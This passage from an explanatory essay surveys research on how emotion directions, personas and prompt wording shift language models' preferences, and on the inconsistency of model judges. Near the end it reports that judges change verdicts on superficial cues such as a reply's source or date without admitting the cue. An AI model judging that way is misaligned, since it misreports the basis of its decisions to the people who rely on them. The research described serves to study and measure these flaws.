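Something resembling emotion can change a model's choices, even though models don't have good and bad days. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activity for each emotion, such as "blissful" or "hostile", which they could measure or strengthen.

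The researchers then asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, using every pair in both orders, and gave each activity an Elo score. The difference between two Elo scores predicts how often Claude would choose one activity over the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points predicts ten wins for every loss. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

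Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (r = −0.74). To test whether the directions affected the choices, the researchers split the activities into two halves and strengthened one emotion's direction only while Claude processed the words describing activities in the first half. Strengthening "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. An option with a 212-point lead wins about 77% of the time, and one that trails by 303 points wins about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the directions that best predicted high scores also raised scores most when strengthened (r = 0.85).

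The researchers applied the emotion to the text of particular options, so they did not test the effect of a general mood. To do that, they would need to strengthen a direction throughout the prompt and check whether some activities gained more than others. They found no sign of a persistent emotional state in Claude's internal activity, although the model can look back at emotional text earlier in a conversation.

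Emotional text in a prompt can also affect a model's judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that emotional context reversed how they ranked a reasonable and an unreasonable claim in up to 20% of cases. Smaller models were more susceptible. People who judged similar material showed no systematic shift, so a model judge could be less steady than a human one here. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that emotional context can also alter a series of decisions, even when nobody intends to manipulate the model.

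### One model, several personas

A prompt can also change whose preferences a model expresses. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for the model answering as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. A fitted utility function therefore depends on the model's instructions as well as the model.

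Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something inside the model that stays the same when the persona changes. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and found a direction in each model's internal activity that predicted those utilities. They found the direction using only the default assistant, then tested it on other personas in the smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. One was an evil persona, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. While the model played that persona, the direction's readings had a correlation of +0.24 with the persona's own utilities, which is higher than expected if the direction encoded only the assistant's tastes.

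Strengthening the direction for one task and weakening it for the other also controlled what the personas chose. Across six personas, the chance of picking a given task rose from about 5% to about 95% as the researchers went from steering most strongly against it to steering most strongly towards it. As with the kitchen robot, part of the representation stays in use while the orderings change. But the shared part seems to register how much the current persona favours a task, so we can't use it to decide which persona's preferences to trust.

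The evidence for sharing between personas is also limited. A correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the evil persona's preferences unexplained. In the larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, steering had no comparable effect, and almost nothing carried over between the assistant and a sadistic persona created by further training. The researchers found no clear sign of a preference that all the personas shared.

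### More answers from the same judge

Model judges make many tests of invariance practical. STONIC's main design called for 978,040 requests, whereas each person in the kidney studies answered 60 questions a session. Each request can start with no record of earlier ones, so a model's repeated answers don't depend on one another as a person's do. Researchers can state the criterion, show two replies in both orders, or change one word of the context and keep everything else the same.

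Repetition removes only noise, though. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's tastes in words and asked six models to stand in for that person. In one kind of question, the models gave the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In another, they saw two offers with prices and said how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose the person would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $250, and up to $220 for one that costs $200. The first is worth $50 more than its price and the second $20 more, so the second would have to become $30 cheaper.

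The researchers looked for the utilities that came closest to fitting all the answers. Each average answer then has three parts:

average answer = answer implied by the utilities + persistent discrepancy + noise

Ford and colleagues found large discrepancies, particularly between the two kinds of question. Repeating the questions more times reduces the noise but doesn't remove the discrepancies. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same difficulty when students priced bets and chose between them, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings of chatbot replies also disagreed with its comparisons of them.

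Newer judges still have this problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested judges with prompt changes that should not have affected the verdict. Averaged over twelve tests, the median of five judges from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the much older GPT-4o. Asking a judge for its reasons may not expose the problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added superficial cues, such as a reply's source or date, and the judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue.

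Developers can average a judge's verdicts over changes they have already decided are irrelevant, such as the order of two replies. But this doesn't work for every context. For example, averaging verdicts over "informative" and "supportive" readings of "helpful" mixes two criteria, and the result may suit nobody.

Model judges are also trained on human writing, and often on human comparisons, and much of that material doesn't record the mood or criterion behind an answer. If the three free-evening contexts were equally common but unlabelled, a judge trained on those choices would rank the run above the film, as a standard learner does. On a tired evening with the friend away, it would consistently recommend the run to someone who wants the film.

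Telling the judge that the person is tired might help, since language models are trained on plenty of text about tired people. But that gives the judge only a general expectation, and this person might like to go for a run after a bad day. Examples of the person's past choices could correct the expectation if the judge generalized correctly from them, which the models in the Deep Value Benchmark often failed to do. At least some of those examples would have to come from evenings when the person was tired and be labeled as such.
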